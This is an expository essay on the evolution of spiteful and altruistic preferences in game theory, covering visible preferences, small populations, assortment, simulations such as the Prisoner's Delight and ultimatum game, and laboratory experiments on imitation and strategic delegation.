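An argument that Arthur Robson published in 1990 explains why recognition matters. Suppose a population is stuck in an inefficient habit. Mutants appear who can recognise each other by a signal that the residents don't notice or can't use. They behave as residents do when they meet residents, so they lose nothing, but they cooperate with each other. They therefore earn slightly more than the residents, and their advantage grows as they spread.

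In models of preference evolution, the preference can be the signal. Alger and Weibull give an example with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. The mutants value mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2. A mutant who meets a selfish resident still defects, because it can see that the resident will defect too. When two mutants meet, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and if they play it, each gets 2 instead of 1.

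The indifferent mutants described earlier use the same strategy in the spiteful lake. To succeed, a mutant has to be kind only to others of its own type, so plain altruism would fail. Two fishers with α = +1 would also cooperate fully with each other, but an altruist that meets a resident with α = −0.2 works only 2.78 hours and gets 13.89. Since a rare altruist meets almost nobody but residents, it dies out.

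This is why, in the result by Dekel and co-authors mentioned earlier, only efficient populations are stable in games with finitely many actions. Visibility can therefore destabilize a spiteful population, even though spite deters others only when they can see it.

However, the mutants need some luck beyond settling on the good equilibrium. Heller and Mohlin mention two objections to the original argument about signals. The residents may already use every available signal, which leaves the mutants none of their own, or they may respond to an unfamiliar signal in a way that hurts the mutants.

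### Opponents who refuse to adapt

An opponent who sees spite may still not respond to it, like the fishers described earlier who always work 4.17 hours. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton model competition between such agents, whose fixed action everyone can see, and "rational" agents, who respond to what they see.

They prove that two kinds of population can then resist invasion, but only weakly. One is made up of rational agents with the stable weight, which is −0.2 in the fishing game. The other is made up of agents who always play the selfish equilibrium, which is 4 hours in the lake. Neither is strictly evolutionarily stable, because in each case some mutant does as well as the residents.

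A stubborn fisher can commit to any hours, but can't do better against residents with α = −0.2 than they do against each other. Such a resident works 5 hours minus a fifth of the other fisher's hours, so a fisher committed to a hours gets a(7.5 − 0.9a). This is largest at 4.17 hours, where it equals 15.63. Spite already leads two residents to work 4.17 hours each, so they get the same 15.63.

In the lake where everyone always works 4 hours, being spiteful does not change how long anyone else works. A fisher with α = −0.2 works 4.2 hours and gets 15.96 instead of 16. A rational selfish fisher works 4 hours and gets 16 like everyone else, so selfish fishers can become more common by chance. If they become common enough, spite becomes useful again. So the theory no longer predicts a single preference when fixed actions are allowed.

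### What thinking costs

DiGiovanni and colleagues break these ties by subtracting a small penalty from the payoff of every rational agent, because working out a best reply to each opponent takes more computation than always doing the same thing.

In a single game, spite dies out if thinking reduces an agent's payoff by even a tiny amount. If everyone fishing the lake has α = −0.2, a fisher who always works 4.17 hours gets the same catch without the loss from thinking, so such fishers take over. Once they have, a fisher who always works 3.96 hours does better than they do, and further changes of this kind lead towards 4. When everybody always works 4 hours, any other fixed number of hours brings in less, and a rational fisher can catch at most 16, minus the loss from thinking. Always playing the selfish equilibrium is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. The proof covers any symmetric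 two-player game with one equilibrium for every pair of weights and one best reply to every action, so it applies to the lake but not to Chicken.

Agents who face many different games would need to learn and store a fixed habit for each one, whereas a single preference can guide their behaviour in all of them. The three authors therefore add a second cost, which applies to each separate number that a strategy has to remember. With two games, an agent with a different fixed action in each incurs this cost twice, while a rational agent incurs it once, for its α, plus the small cost of being rational.

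They tested the idea in simulations with two versions of the quadratic game, both with m = 1. A share p of encounters used k = k₁, and the rest used k = k₂. Each population had 10 agents and ran for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switched to the strategy that did best against a randomly chosen member of the population, but occasionally switched to a random strategy. The cost of rationality was 0.00001. In the first three experiments below, the cost per remembered number was 0.001 or 0.002. They chose these values to be roughly the smallest that almost always produced a rational population.

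| Games | What evolved |
|---|---|
| **k₁ from −0.9 to 0.9, k₂ = 0.001, equally common** | Spite for clearly negative k₁ and altruism for clearly positive k₁, both stronger for larger values; α near zero for k₁ between −0.1 and 0.1; a single fixed action at k₁ = −0.01 |
| **k₁ = −0.5, k₂ = +0.5, in varying shares** | Less altruism as substitutes became more common, but still some when both games were equally common |
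| **k₁ = −0.75, k₂ = +0.05, in varying shares** | Spite once about 10% of encounters were of the first kind, with little change beyond that |
| **k₁ = −0.5, k₂ = +0.5, with a varying cost per number** | Close to selfish equilibrium play at zero cost; rational agents with a stable α in every mix tested once the cost reached 0.0015 |

The second experiment tilts towards altruism because players affect each other more in the game with complements. Selfish players work 0.67 hours each when k is +0.5, but only 0.4 when it is −0.5. By the earlier formula for the gain from a little altruism, one encounter with complements counts for as much as 2.8 with substitutes. The pressures towards altruism and spite should then cancel when about 74% of encounters involve substitutes. This roughly fits the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who report a stable α of only 0.0004 when the share was 70%.

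The third experiment shows the same thing in reverse. The few strongly competitive encounters outweigh the many nearly neutral ones, and an agent with only one α is spiteful in both. Averaging over all the situations an agent faces could therefore give the wrong idea of the preference it will acquire.

In the last experiment, whether a population benefited from having a preference depended on which kind evolved. Populations with the stable α had the highest total payoffs in the experiment when up to 70% of encounters involved substitutes, but nearly the lowest when 90% did. At intermediate costs, populations often alternated between rational selfish agents and agents with a separate fixed action for each game.

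How convincing these results are depends on the costs. A cost of 0.0015 per number is 150 times the cost of rationality. It is only about 1% of what two selfish fishers earn in the game with k = −0.5, but more than twice the advantage that a fisher with α = −0.2 has over a selfish one when facing a selfish neighbour. The authors concede that the ratio may look unrealistically large, but argue that the cost of learning to reason is incurred once, while the cost of habits recurs with each new situation an agent has to learn and recognise. That is plausible for an agent that faces many different situations, but the simulations assume it, and with only two games they don't test how the costs grow with the number of situations.

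### Can complexity stop the handshake?

The mutants with the secret handshake need more abilities than any other type, since they have to recognise their own kind and switch between two ways of behaving. If this reduces their fitness more than ordinary rationality would, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they cannot invade a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium, because they can at best match the residents' payoff before the extra loss is subtracted. For agents who play several games, where spite can survive, DiGiovanni and colleagues only conjecture that a large enough loss would keep the mutants out.

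A fixed penalty is much better at stopping rare mutants than at stopping a group. In the spiteful lake, two handshakers who meet each get 1.04 more than two residents do. Suppose the handshake lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 more than ordinary spite does. A single mutant almost never meets another, so it loses out. But if mutants reach about 1% of the population, by chance or because several arrive together, they meet often enough to make up for the penalty, and then they spread.

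## How do population size and matching change the result?

A lone handshaker fails because one mutant has almost no effect on a very large population. Most of the theory so far has assumed such populations, in which one neighbour's loss barely changes what everyone else earns on average. In a small population, that loss does change the average, and selection favours agents that earn more than the average. An agent can therefore spread by lowering its rivals' earnings, even if they know nothing about its preferences and never back down.

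### Pulling the others down

Suppose eleven people fish the lake, meeting in random pairs, and each works a fixed, inherited number of hours. Ten work 4 hours, as selfish fishers do in equilibrium, and the eleventh works 4.1. The eleventh gets 15.99, less than the 16 it would get by working 4. Anyone who meets the eleventh gets 15.8 instead of 16. Each of the others does so in one encounter out of ten, so they average 15.98, which is less than the eleventh gets. The eleventh's extra work harms both parties, which makes it spite in the biologist's sense.

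Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest*, extended the idea of evolutionary stability to finite populations. Among N agents, a single mutant who plays x meets only residents, who play y, and so it gets w(x, y). A resident meets the mutant in one encounter out of N − 1 and another resident in the rest. The mutant's lead over the residents is

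w(x, y) − w(y, x)/(N − 1) − w(y, y)(N − 2)/(N − 1)

Only the first two terms contain x, and together they are the subjective utility of an agent with α = −1/(N − 1). Selection therefore favours agents that act as if they had this weight, whether or not they have preferences.

In the quadratic game, everyone then plays m/(2 − k(1 + α)). With m = 10 this gives:

| Population | Implied α | Effort and payoff, k = −1/2 | Effort and payoff, k = +1/2 |
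|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | −1 | 5; 12.50 | 5; 37.50 |
| **6** | −0.2 | 4.17; 15.63 | 6.25; 42.97 |
| **11** | −0.1 | 4.08; 15.83 | 6.45; 43.70 |
| **101** | −0.01 | 4.01; 15.98 | 6.64; 44.37 |
| **Very large** | 0 | 4; 16 | 6.67; 44.44 |

The last column shows that the pressure towards spite is just as strong with strategic complements. Agents work less than selfish ones would, because their effort helps their partners. With complements, commitment through visible preferences favours altruism instead.

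Unlike the benefit of commitment, the pressure to harm others for relative standing weakens as the population grows. When one of eleven fishers harms a neighbour, the other nine gain as much relative standing as the one who did it, and they give up nothing. The more bystanders there are, the smaller the spiteful fisher's share of the benefit. A committed fisher benefits directly when the neighbour backs down, so does not depend on such a share. By coincidence, fishers with inherited hours in a population of six end up working as long as fishers in a very large population where everyone has a visible weight of −0.2.

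### Both pressures at once

If members of a small population can also see each other's preferences, the two effects combine. Alger and Weibull give a general condition for this in *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule*. Let σ be the weight that selection puts on the other player's payoff, here −1/(N − 1). Let E be the externality and B the slope of the neighbour's best reply.

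Suppose everybody has weight α and one player does slightly more. Its own payoff changes by −αE directly and by BE through the neighbour's reaction. The neighbour's payoff changes by E directly and by −αBE through that same reaction. At the stable weight, the change in the player's own payoff plus σ times the change in the neighbour's is zero, which gives

α = (σ + B)/(1 + σB)

When N is very large, σ is zero and this is the earlier result, α = B. In the quadratic game, B is k(1 + α)/2, and the stable weights are:

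| Population | Substitutes, k = −1/2 | Complements, k = +1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | −1 | −1 |
| **3** | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| **5** | −0.39 | 0 |
| **11** | −0.28 | +0.21 |
| **101** | −0.21 | +0.32 |
| **Very large** | −0.20 | +0.33 |

Both pressures favour spite under strategic substitutes but conflict under complements. In this example, they cancel under complements when the population is five. In smaller populations, complements also produce spite, so the rule that complements favour altruism holds only if the population is large enough.

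Spite is harder to sustain when preferences are hidden, but a small population still helps it. Alger and Weibull describe a model by Huck and Oechssler in which players split 2 units in the ultimatum game without seeing each other's type. If an unfair offer leaves the responder 0.1, a mutant who rejects such offers gives up 0.1 each time it responds. But the other players sometimes make offers to the mutant and lose 1.9 when it refuses, a loss the mutant avoids because it never plays against itself. Among ten players who all make unfair offers, the mutant earns 1.9 from one turn in each role, while the others average about 1.79. With more than twenty players, the mutant would earn less than the others. Ok and Vega-Redondo's result on hidden preferences also depends on population size. Under their assumptions, selfishness is stable in a large enough population but may not be in a small one.

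### Four drivers who always crash

In Chicken, a small change in the number of drivers can determine whether anyone ever swerves. Suppose there are four drivers, each of whom inherits a fixed tendency to dare. If they all dare every time, they each get 0. If one is replaced by a mutant who always swerves, the mutant gets 1 in every encounter. Each of the other three meets the mutant in one encounter out of three and gets 4, for an average of 4/3. Swerving raises the mutant's own payoff but raises everyone else's by more, so the tendency to swerve dies out.

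With six drivers, the others meet the swerver only one time in five and get an average payoff of 0.8, so swerving spreads. In a population of eleven, the stable rate of daring is two thirds, still above the one half expected in a very large population.

Konrad and Morath (2013) apply the same idea to war in *Evolutionary determinants of war*. The players are a small set of rivals, such as the countries of one region, who can accept a peaceful division or fight. Preferences that are stable in Schaffer's sense lead them to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept in Nash equilibrium.

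### Copying the most successful firm

Relative standing also matters when people copy whoever is doing best, even if nobody dies or reproduces. In the delegation example, the price is 150 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. When both firms produce 40 units, each earns 1,600. If one raises its output to 45, the price falls to 65, and that firm earns 1,575 while its rival earns 1,400. The change costs the first firm 25 and its rival 200. If both then copy the more profitable firm, both produce 45.

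Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above 30, the one that sells more earns more. Copying pushes output up until each firm produces 60, the price is 30 and neither makes a profit. If one firm then cuts back to 50, it earns 500 and its rival earns 600. Both earn more than before, but the firm that cut back earns less than its rival, so it copies the rival and returns to 60.

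Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome, because 60 is what each firm would be content to produce if it believed it couldn't affect the price. Vega Redondo (1996) proved that imitation leads there with any number of identical firms, provided they also experiment occasionally. Schipper (2001) describes the process in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. In each period, every firm has some chance of reconsidering its output. If it does, it usually copies an output that earned the most in the previous period, but with a small probability it picks one at random. As these experiments become rarer, the share of time the market spends at the competitive outcome approaches one.

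This happens because when all firms produce some other common output, a single experiment with the competitive output is enough to move them all to it, but once they are there, a single experiment is never enough to move them away.

In a market, unlike in the lake, the total pressure toward spite doesn't fade as the population grows. Selection still gives each rival's profit a weight of −1/(N − 1), but extra output lowers the price for all N − 1 rivals at once. Imitators bring the price down to 30 whether there are two of them or eleven. The gap between imitators and selfish firms shrinks as the number of firms grows, but only because selfish firms come closer to competition. With two selfish firms the price is 70, and with eleven it is 40.

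### Where substitution comes in

So far, the relative-payoff route has not needed strategic substitution. *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) shows what strategic substitution adds. The paper studies games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and on an aggregate of everyone's actions, such as total output. An "aggregate-taking" player chooses the action that would be best if the aggregate were fixed, as a price-taking firm does. In the lake with two fishers, aggregate-taking players fish for 5 hours each, the same as in the table.

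Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that if the gain from doing more shrinks as the aggregate rises, an aggregate-taking choice is always stable in Schaffer's sense. If it is strictly the best choice given the aggregate, it also earns more than any other action, however many players have switched to that action, and imitation with rare experiments leads to it. When several players switch to doing more, the aggregate rises and doing more becomes a worse choice, so they earn less than the players who did not switch.

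When the gain from doing more grows with the aggregate, an aggregate-taking choice need not be stable, although any stable choice is aggregate-taking. In Alós-Ferrer and Ania's example, people look for trading partners, and each person's search makes everyone else's more productive. There may be no stable level of effort unless the cost of searching rises steeply enough.

So on this route the pressure toward spite comes from the small population, and substitution makes the spiteful outcome secure. The condition also differs slightly from strategic substitution between players, because the aggregate includes the player's own action. A market in which firms choose quantities satisfies it whenever demand slopes down, but the firms' outputs are strategic substitutes only under a further assumption about demand.

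The damage can be greater than any that visible preferences caused in the lake example. In Alós-Ferrer and Ania's model of a shared resource, selfish users already overuse it because they ignore the harm to others. Aggregate-taking users also ignore the harm to themselves, so they keep adding effort until the average return just covers its cost and none of them gains anything from the resource.

### Agents who want to be ahead

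The imitators don't know that they are being spiteful, and their rivals don't react until the next round. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, study groups in which everyone plays a best reply but some players care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the group's average. They look for games in which these players earn strictly more than the selfish players in the same group.

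A spiteful mutant can spread more easily in a small population than in a very large one. In the earlier example with complements, the spiteful player got 43.1 and its selfish partner 41.6, but two selfish players got 44.4 each, so spite dies out in a large population. In a population of three, each of the two selfish residents meets the spiteful player half the time, so they average 43.0. This is less than the spiteful player's 43.1, so spite spreads. In a population of four, the selfish residents average 43.5 and spite dies out again.

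Koçkesen and colleagues show that, with two players and strict complements, the player who cares about rank always earns more than the selfish player unless both choose the same action. If the player who cares about rank were behind, it could draw level by copying the selfish player's action. Copying would also raise its own payoff, because with complements an action that is a best reply to a different action is an even better reply to itself. A player who wants both money and rank would therefore never stay behind.

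The result needs more conditions when actions are strategic substitutes. The players must affect each other's payoffs, the choice must be smooth, and the game must have only one equilibrium when everyone is selfish. The standard two-firm quantity-setting market meets these conditions. Koçkesen and colleagues use a version of Chicken, which doesn't meet them, as their counterexample. Two drivers who swerve get 10 each, two who crash get 1 each, and a driver who dares alone gets 15 while the other gets 5. In one equilibrium, the selfish driver dares and the driver who cares about rank swerves, because crashing would lower its own payoff too much, so it gets 5 and the selfish driver gets 15.

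Koçkesen and colleagues also distinguish this advantage from the "spiteful effect", the possibility of hurting others more than oneself by leaving an equilibrium. The advantage requires the spiteful effect, but the effect doesn't guarantee it, because rational opponents adjust. In *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, Hehenkamp finds the same advantage in games that have neither substitution nor complementarity throughout. Wanting to be ahead can therefore be an advantage outside games of strategic substitution.

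### Whose results do people copy?

The result depends on agents comparing themselves with the rivals they are harming. Nicolaas Vriend (2000) showed this with a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps and recombines the rules that have scored best. Simulated firms moved towards the competitive output when they copied each other's rules, but towards the selfish equilibrium when each used the same algorithm on its own record alone.

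In the two-firm market, a firm that looks only at its own record, which leaves out its rival's losses, sees that it earned 1,575 with 45 units and 1,600 with 40, so it goes back to 40.

Human subjects respond to the same difference. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) had participants run firms in small laboratory markets and varied what they could find out. Those who learned what their competitors produced and earned competed harder, while those who knew more about demand and costs competed less. In a later experiment, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) found that participants who saw their direct competitors' results produced more than those who saw the results of people in the same position in other markets.

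Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that even the slightest difference in firms' costs breaks Vega Redondo's result, the theory behind these experiments. Suppose that one of two firms has fixed costs 10 lower than the other's. Both produce 60, and then the lower-cost firm cuts its output to 59. Selling less would put its profit 1 below its rival's, but its cost advantage is worth 10, so it still earns more and the rival copies the cut. If firms change output in small enough steps, the market can drift to any output that both firms share, and in the long run it spends some time at each one.

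However, when Apesteguia and colleagues tested this in the laboratory, the competitive outcome was still a good predictor of what happened. The result therefore seems more dependable in practice than in the model, perhaps because people don't copy a slightly richer rival as mechanically as the model's firms do. The participants in these experiments acted as spiteful agents would, which is enough to lower everyone's profits. But their behavior is little evidence of what they wanted, and they need not have disliked each other.

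### Meeting one's own kind

The result also assumes that agents meet at random. Relatives and neighbours meet more often than strangers and are more likely to have inherited or learned the same preferences. Biologists and economists measure this by the degree of assortment, σ. For a rare mutant in a large population, σ is the share of its encounters that are with other mutants. If two full siblings interact and one has a rare inherited trait, the other has it with probability one half, so σ is 1/2.

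Assortment favours kindness because a mutant that often meets its own kind gets back part of what it does to others. If agents inherit actions, selection makes them act as if α equalled σ. This is Hamilton's rule, under which an act that reduces the actor's fitness spreads if the loss is less than the recipient's gain multiplied by the two parties' relatedness.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, show that the rule changes when evolution works on rules of behaviour instead of actions. In social dilemmas, there is then less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts if the actions are substitutes, and more if they are complements. In terms of preferences that others can see, the stable α is below σ for substitutes and above it for complements. (The theorem says where a stable weight must lie if there is one, and assumes that every pair of weights leads to a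 single, smoothly varying equilibrium.)

The formula for small populations applies here too, with a positive σ. For the quadratic game it gives:

| Degree of assortment | Substitutes, k = −1/2 | Complements, k = +1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (strangers)** | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| **1/8 (first cousins)** | −0.10 | +0.47 |
| **1/4 (half-siblings)** | 0 | +0.59 |
| **1/2 (full siblings)** | +0.23 | +0.77 |

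In the lake, substitution still makes siblings less kind than their relatedness would suggest, but it produces spite only if σ is below 1/4. In the earlier public-goods game, full siblings likewise evolve a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Each gives 1.21, compared with 1.31 under Hamilton's rule for actions and 1 for selfish players.

Assortment can eliminate strong spite from Chicken. Suppose drivers meet their own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise, and selfish drivers who meet each other toss coins. A rare, strongly spiteful driver gets 4 against selfish drivers but crashes whenever it meets its own type, so it averages 4(1 − r). The selfish residents average 2. Spite can therefore invade if r is below one half, and otherwise dies out.

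Alger and Weibull report that when preferences are hidden, assortment favours a partly "Kantian" preference rather than ordinary altruism. An agent with this preference considers how it would do if, with probability σ, the other player did the same as it does. In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, Alger and Lehmann also model agents that can recognise each other's types and adjust their preferences accordingly. Several types are then generally stable, including one that is fully Kantian towards its own type and less so towards others. The model only allows Kantian weights from zero to one, so it cannot show whether spite would have done better.

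### Meeting one's own kind less often

If meeting one's own kind more often than chance favours altruism, meeting it less often than chance should favour spite. Hamilton (1970) explained spite in a similar way. He measured relatedness against the population average, so anyone less similar to the actor than average has negative relatedness to the actor. An act that harms such individuals can spread even if it also harms the actor.

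Negative relatedness is the small-population effect in another form. If an agent's relatedness to itself is 1 and its relatedness to the whole population, including itself, averages zero, then its relatedness to the N − 1 others must average −1/(N − 1), the same weight as in Schaffer's condition. Both results arise because no agent meets itself, so each mutant has one fewer mutant to meet than a resident does. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* notes that finite populations therefore always contain some of the anticorrelation that spite needs.

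Agents can avoid their own kind more strongly if they can choose whom they meet or harm. This doesn't help a rare spiteful mutant in a very large population, because it almost never meets its own kind anyway. Avoidance begins to matter once spite is fairly common.

In Chicken, for example, suppose that strongly spiteful drivers always meet selfish ones when there are enough selfish drivers. Up to half the population can then be spiteful without two spiteful drivers ever crashing into each other, and each spiteful driver gets 4 every time. Past one half, some spiteful drivers have to meet each other, but their share keeps growing until it settles at 80%, compared with 67% under random matching. Everyone then averages 1 instead of 4/3. Because avoiding each other has made spiteful drivers more common, 60% of meetings now end in a crash, up from 47%.

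## What have simulations and laboratory experiments found?

The example at the end of the last section assumed that spiteful drivers avoid each other. In a simulation, agents can learn whom to meet, and their population can shrink or die out while spite spreads through it. Most simulations of spite model acts, though. Their agents have no weight α and instead inherit or copy a rule, such as "harm everyone" or "refuse unfair offers".

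The philosophers Smead and Forber (2019), in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, use a game called the Prisoner's Delight, in which a spiteful agent pays c to take b from the other. The row player gets:

| | Other is social | Other is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | b + c | c |
| **Spiteful** | b | 0 |

A player gets c more by being social, whatever the other player does. Because this difference is constant, the actions are neither strategic substitutes nor complements. Everyone also follows a fixed rule, so nobody can be intimidated into backing down. Spite can therefore spread here only if it reduces others' payoffs more than the spiteful agent's own.

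### Spite in a shrinking population

One spiteful agent among N lowers each rival's average payoff by b/(N − 1) and its own by c. It therefore loses less than each rival does when N is less than b/c + 1. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.01, this holds for fewer than 71 agents.

Under this rule, raising b makes social populations richer but also gives spiteful agents more to destroy, so spite can survive in larger populations. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* argues that this problem may partly go away when costs and benefits are synergistic instead of simply adding up as they do here.

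Hamilton, the biologist who explained spite by negative relatedness, didn't think small populations mattered much. He argued that a population small enough for spite to be advantageous would already be in danger, and that a spiteful mutation would probably drive it extinct. Smead and Forber tested this by letting population size vary. In each generation, an agent reproduces with a probability equal to its average payoff plus 0.1 and dies with probability N/ρ, where N is the population size and ρ is the carrying capacity.

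Births and deaths balance when N equals ρ times the chance of reproducing. With ρ = 200 and the payoffs above, a social population settles at about 162 agents and a spiteful one at about 20. These sizes fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 71, the social population above it and the spiteful one below, so each population reaches a size at which its own behaviour does best.

The simulations began with between one and ten agents of each type and ran for 10,000 generations. Hamilton was right about the poorest environments, where ρ was 50 or 100 and spiteful populations faced a real risk of extinction. Social behaviour usually won when ρ was 400. Spite did best when ρ was 200, where it could last for a long time if c was small.

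### Spite towards strangers only

Smead and Forber then added agents that harm only those of a different type. These conditional agents get b + c from each other, as social agents do, and they took over in at least 89% of simulations across the same range of costs and carrying capacities. They took over much more slowly when they could appear only by mutation. With c = 0.1, they dominated 2.4% of populations after 10,000 generations and 61.7% after a million.

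That version assumes that agents recognise their own type without error. In a more demanding version, each agent first sends one of two signals, then uses the signal it receives to decide whether to harm the other. Signals and behaviour mutate independently, so an agent can send the right signal and still be spiteful. The table gives the average make-up of 1,000 populations over 100,000 generations, with ρ = 200. It omits the few agents that harm those sending their own signal.

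| Cost of harming (c) | Always social | Harms only other signallers | Always spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 57% | 42% | 0.2% |
| **0.05** | 37% | 62% | 0.4% |
| **0.01** | 9% | 51% | 35% |

In a very large population, conditional spite should lose slightly to plain social behaviour, because it wastes c each time it meets a mutant with the wrong signal. Smead and Forber attribute its success to chance and to the small advantage of harming others in a finite population.

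These agents resemble the secret-handshake mutants, except that they punish strangers, whereas the mutants only decline to help them. If everyone in a population is an agent of this kind and sends the same signal, they harm nobody. Estimating harm from the number of spiteful agents can therefore greatly overstate it.

### Learning whom to visit

Spite can spread in larger populations if agents can choose whom they interact with. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated 50 agents playing the Prisoner's Delight, with b + c = 1. Half began as social and half as spiteful. In each of a million rounds, every agent chose one other to visit, and was more likely to return to those it had gained more from visiting. Occasionally an agent copied the behaviour of another it often met, if the other agent's average payoff per meeting was higher.

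All agents, including spiteful ones, learn to visit social agents. Social agents therefore receive many visitors, some of them spiteful, while spiteful agents are rarely visited and mostly meet the victims they choose. In every run, the population ended up with only one type of agent, and that type was spiteful when b was large enough relative to c. Each agent in a spiteful population gets a payoff of 0, compared with 1 in a social population.

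A simplified version of the model shows how a single spiteful agent can cause spite to spread. Suppose the spiteful agent visits one social agent and receives no visitors. It averages b = 0.8, and its host gets c = 0.2. The host also visits one social agent and receives, on average, one social visitor, earning 1 each time. The host therefore averages 2.2/3, or 0.73, and may copy its more successful visitor. In general, spite spreads when 3b − c is greater than 2. This happens when the host loses more than three times as much as the spiteful agent does, compared with the 1 that each would earn from a social interaction.

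The agents that the visitor left alone get 1 each, more than either the visitor or the host. Spite spreads anyway, because the host compares itself with the agents it meets. The usual rule for negative assortment, which applies to the population as a whole, does not account for this. In the simplified model, when spite invades, agents on average meet their own type slightly more often than chance.

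Other parts of the model matter just as much:

- If agents copy whoever has the highest total payoff, spite quickly dies out. In the example, the host's three meetings bring it 2.2 in total and the visitor's one meeting brings 0.8.
- Agents have to forget old ties. Spite emerged when ties faded by 1% per round, but not when they faded by 0.1%, because agents then kept visiting former friends who had turned spiteful.
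- Victims cannot refuse a visit. Only the visitor learns from a meeting, and a social agent has no way to shut its door.

Slow learning about partners, however, only delayed the result. When Fulker and colleagues replaced copying with a process closer to biological reproduction, spite still emerged often, though less reliably.

The first of these conditions is the hardest to accept as general. An agent with one good meeting a day is not obviously more successful than an agent with three, and if success means offspring or total income, the model predicts the opposite result. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* that no earlier experiment had looked at whether spiteful behaviour spreads among people by social learning.

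### Spite that produces fair offers

In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer costs the responder a little and the proposer a lot. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, used a small version in which the proposer either splits 1 unit equally or keeps 0.9. Each agent plays both roles. There are four strategies:

| Strategy | Offers | Response to unfair offers |
|---|---|---|
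| **Selfish** | Unfair | Accepts |
| **Spiteful** | Unfair | Rejects |
| **Generous** | Fair | Accepts |
| **Fair-minded** | Fair | Rejects |

Forber and Smead simulated 10,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of strategies. More successful strategies grew in proportion to their lead over the average. With probability r, an agent met someone with a different strategy; otherwise, it met a random member of the population.

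| r | Ends all selfish | Ends generous and fair-minded | Ends spiteful and generous | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| **0.10** | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| **0.15** | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| **0.30** | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

A selfish population becomes unstable once r exceeds 1/9, the ratio of the 0.1 that a spiteful responder gives up to the 0.9 it destroys. In a small population r is 1/(N − 1), so chance meetings alone would be enough to make a selfish population unstable if it had fewer than ten agents. Fair offers then survive because rejecting one would reduce the responder's payoff as much as the proposer's, so a spiteful responder would gain nothing by rejecting it.

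Mutation strengthens the effect. When one offspring in a thousand had a random strategy, the fair-minded populations no longer lasted. Mutation kept reintroducing unfair offers, and fair-minded agents lost payoff by rejecting them, while generous agents did not. Without negative assortment, every population ended up almost entirely selfish. At r = 0.15, all of them became a mix of spiteful and generous agents, with 47% of offers fair.

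These populations are fairer but have lower average payoffs. At r = 0.15 without mutation, about 54% of the agents in the mixed population are spiteful, and the average payoff from playing both roles once is 0.76, compared with 1 if everyone were selfish or everyone were fair.

Strategic substitution has a different role here than in the theory. It helps generous agents survive, because the more often responders reject unfair offers, the less a proposer gains by making one. Proposers cannot see whom they are facing, so a spiteful responder never gets a better offer because of its spite. Spite instead spreads by making others poorer, under the same rule as in the Prisoner's Delight.

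### A sudden jump in spite

In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) gave group labels to agents in the ultimatum game. Offers and demands could each be low (0.1) or high (0.5), and "spiteful" again meant offering little and demanding a lot. Half of the eight possible strategies were prejudiced. A prejudiced agent raised low offers and reduced high demands by an amount e when playing with other prejudiced agents, and treated unprejudiced agents worse where the limits allowed.

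Agents in populations of 10, 20 or 100 met at random, and more successful agents were more likely to reproduce. In the largest population under strong selection, nearly all agents became prejudiced. Spite stayed rare until e reached 0.2, then jumped to about half the population. Patra and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, like water freezing, and warn that strong prejudice could trigger spite without any earlier sign.

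The payoffs make the jump seem less alarming, because it comes at the point where prejudiced spiteful agents stop being spiteful to each other. When e is 0.15, two of these agents offer each other 0.25 and demand 0.35, so they reject each other's offers and get nothing. When e is 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25, so they accept.

Above that point, every offer between two prejudiced agents succeeds, whatever their strategies. A prejudiced agent that offers little and accepts anything then earns exactly as much from other prejudiced agents as a "spiteful" one does. Because almost all agents are prejudiced, spiteful agents rarely have a chance to act spitefully. The equal earnings would explain why the spiteful share settles near a half.

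This also fits their finding, reported without the data, that spite did not rise sharply when prejudiced agents were hostile to outsiders but did not favour their own kind. Unlike the spite in the Prisoner's Delight, this kind became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100, because it depends on agents recognising their own group rather than on the population being small. It requires neither strategic substitution nor backing down.

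### Do owners hire aggressive managers?

Experiments on delegation come closer to the theory, because one side's goals are public and the other side can respond to them. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had 72 students in Berlin play the owners and managers of competing pairs of firms. The price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. In each of 15 "years", owners chose between paying their managers for profit alone and adding a bonus for sales. Everyone learned what the owners had chosen, and the managers then set output.

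In theory an owner always does better with the bonus, and one who uses it alone earns 448 instead of 400. The students behaved differently:

| | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year | New rival, one output decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners choosing the bonus** | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| **Output with bonus, rival without** | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| **Output without bonus, rival with** | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
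| **Output when neither has it** | 20 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 |

(In the second and third columns of results, managers set output four times a year.)

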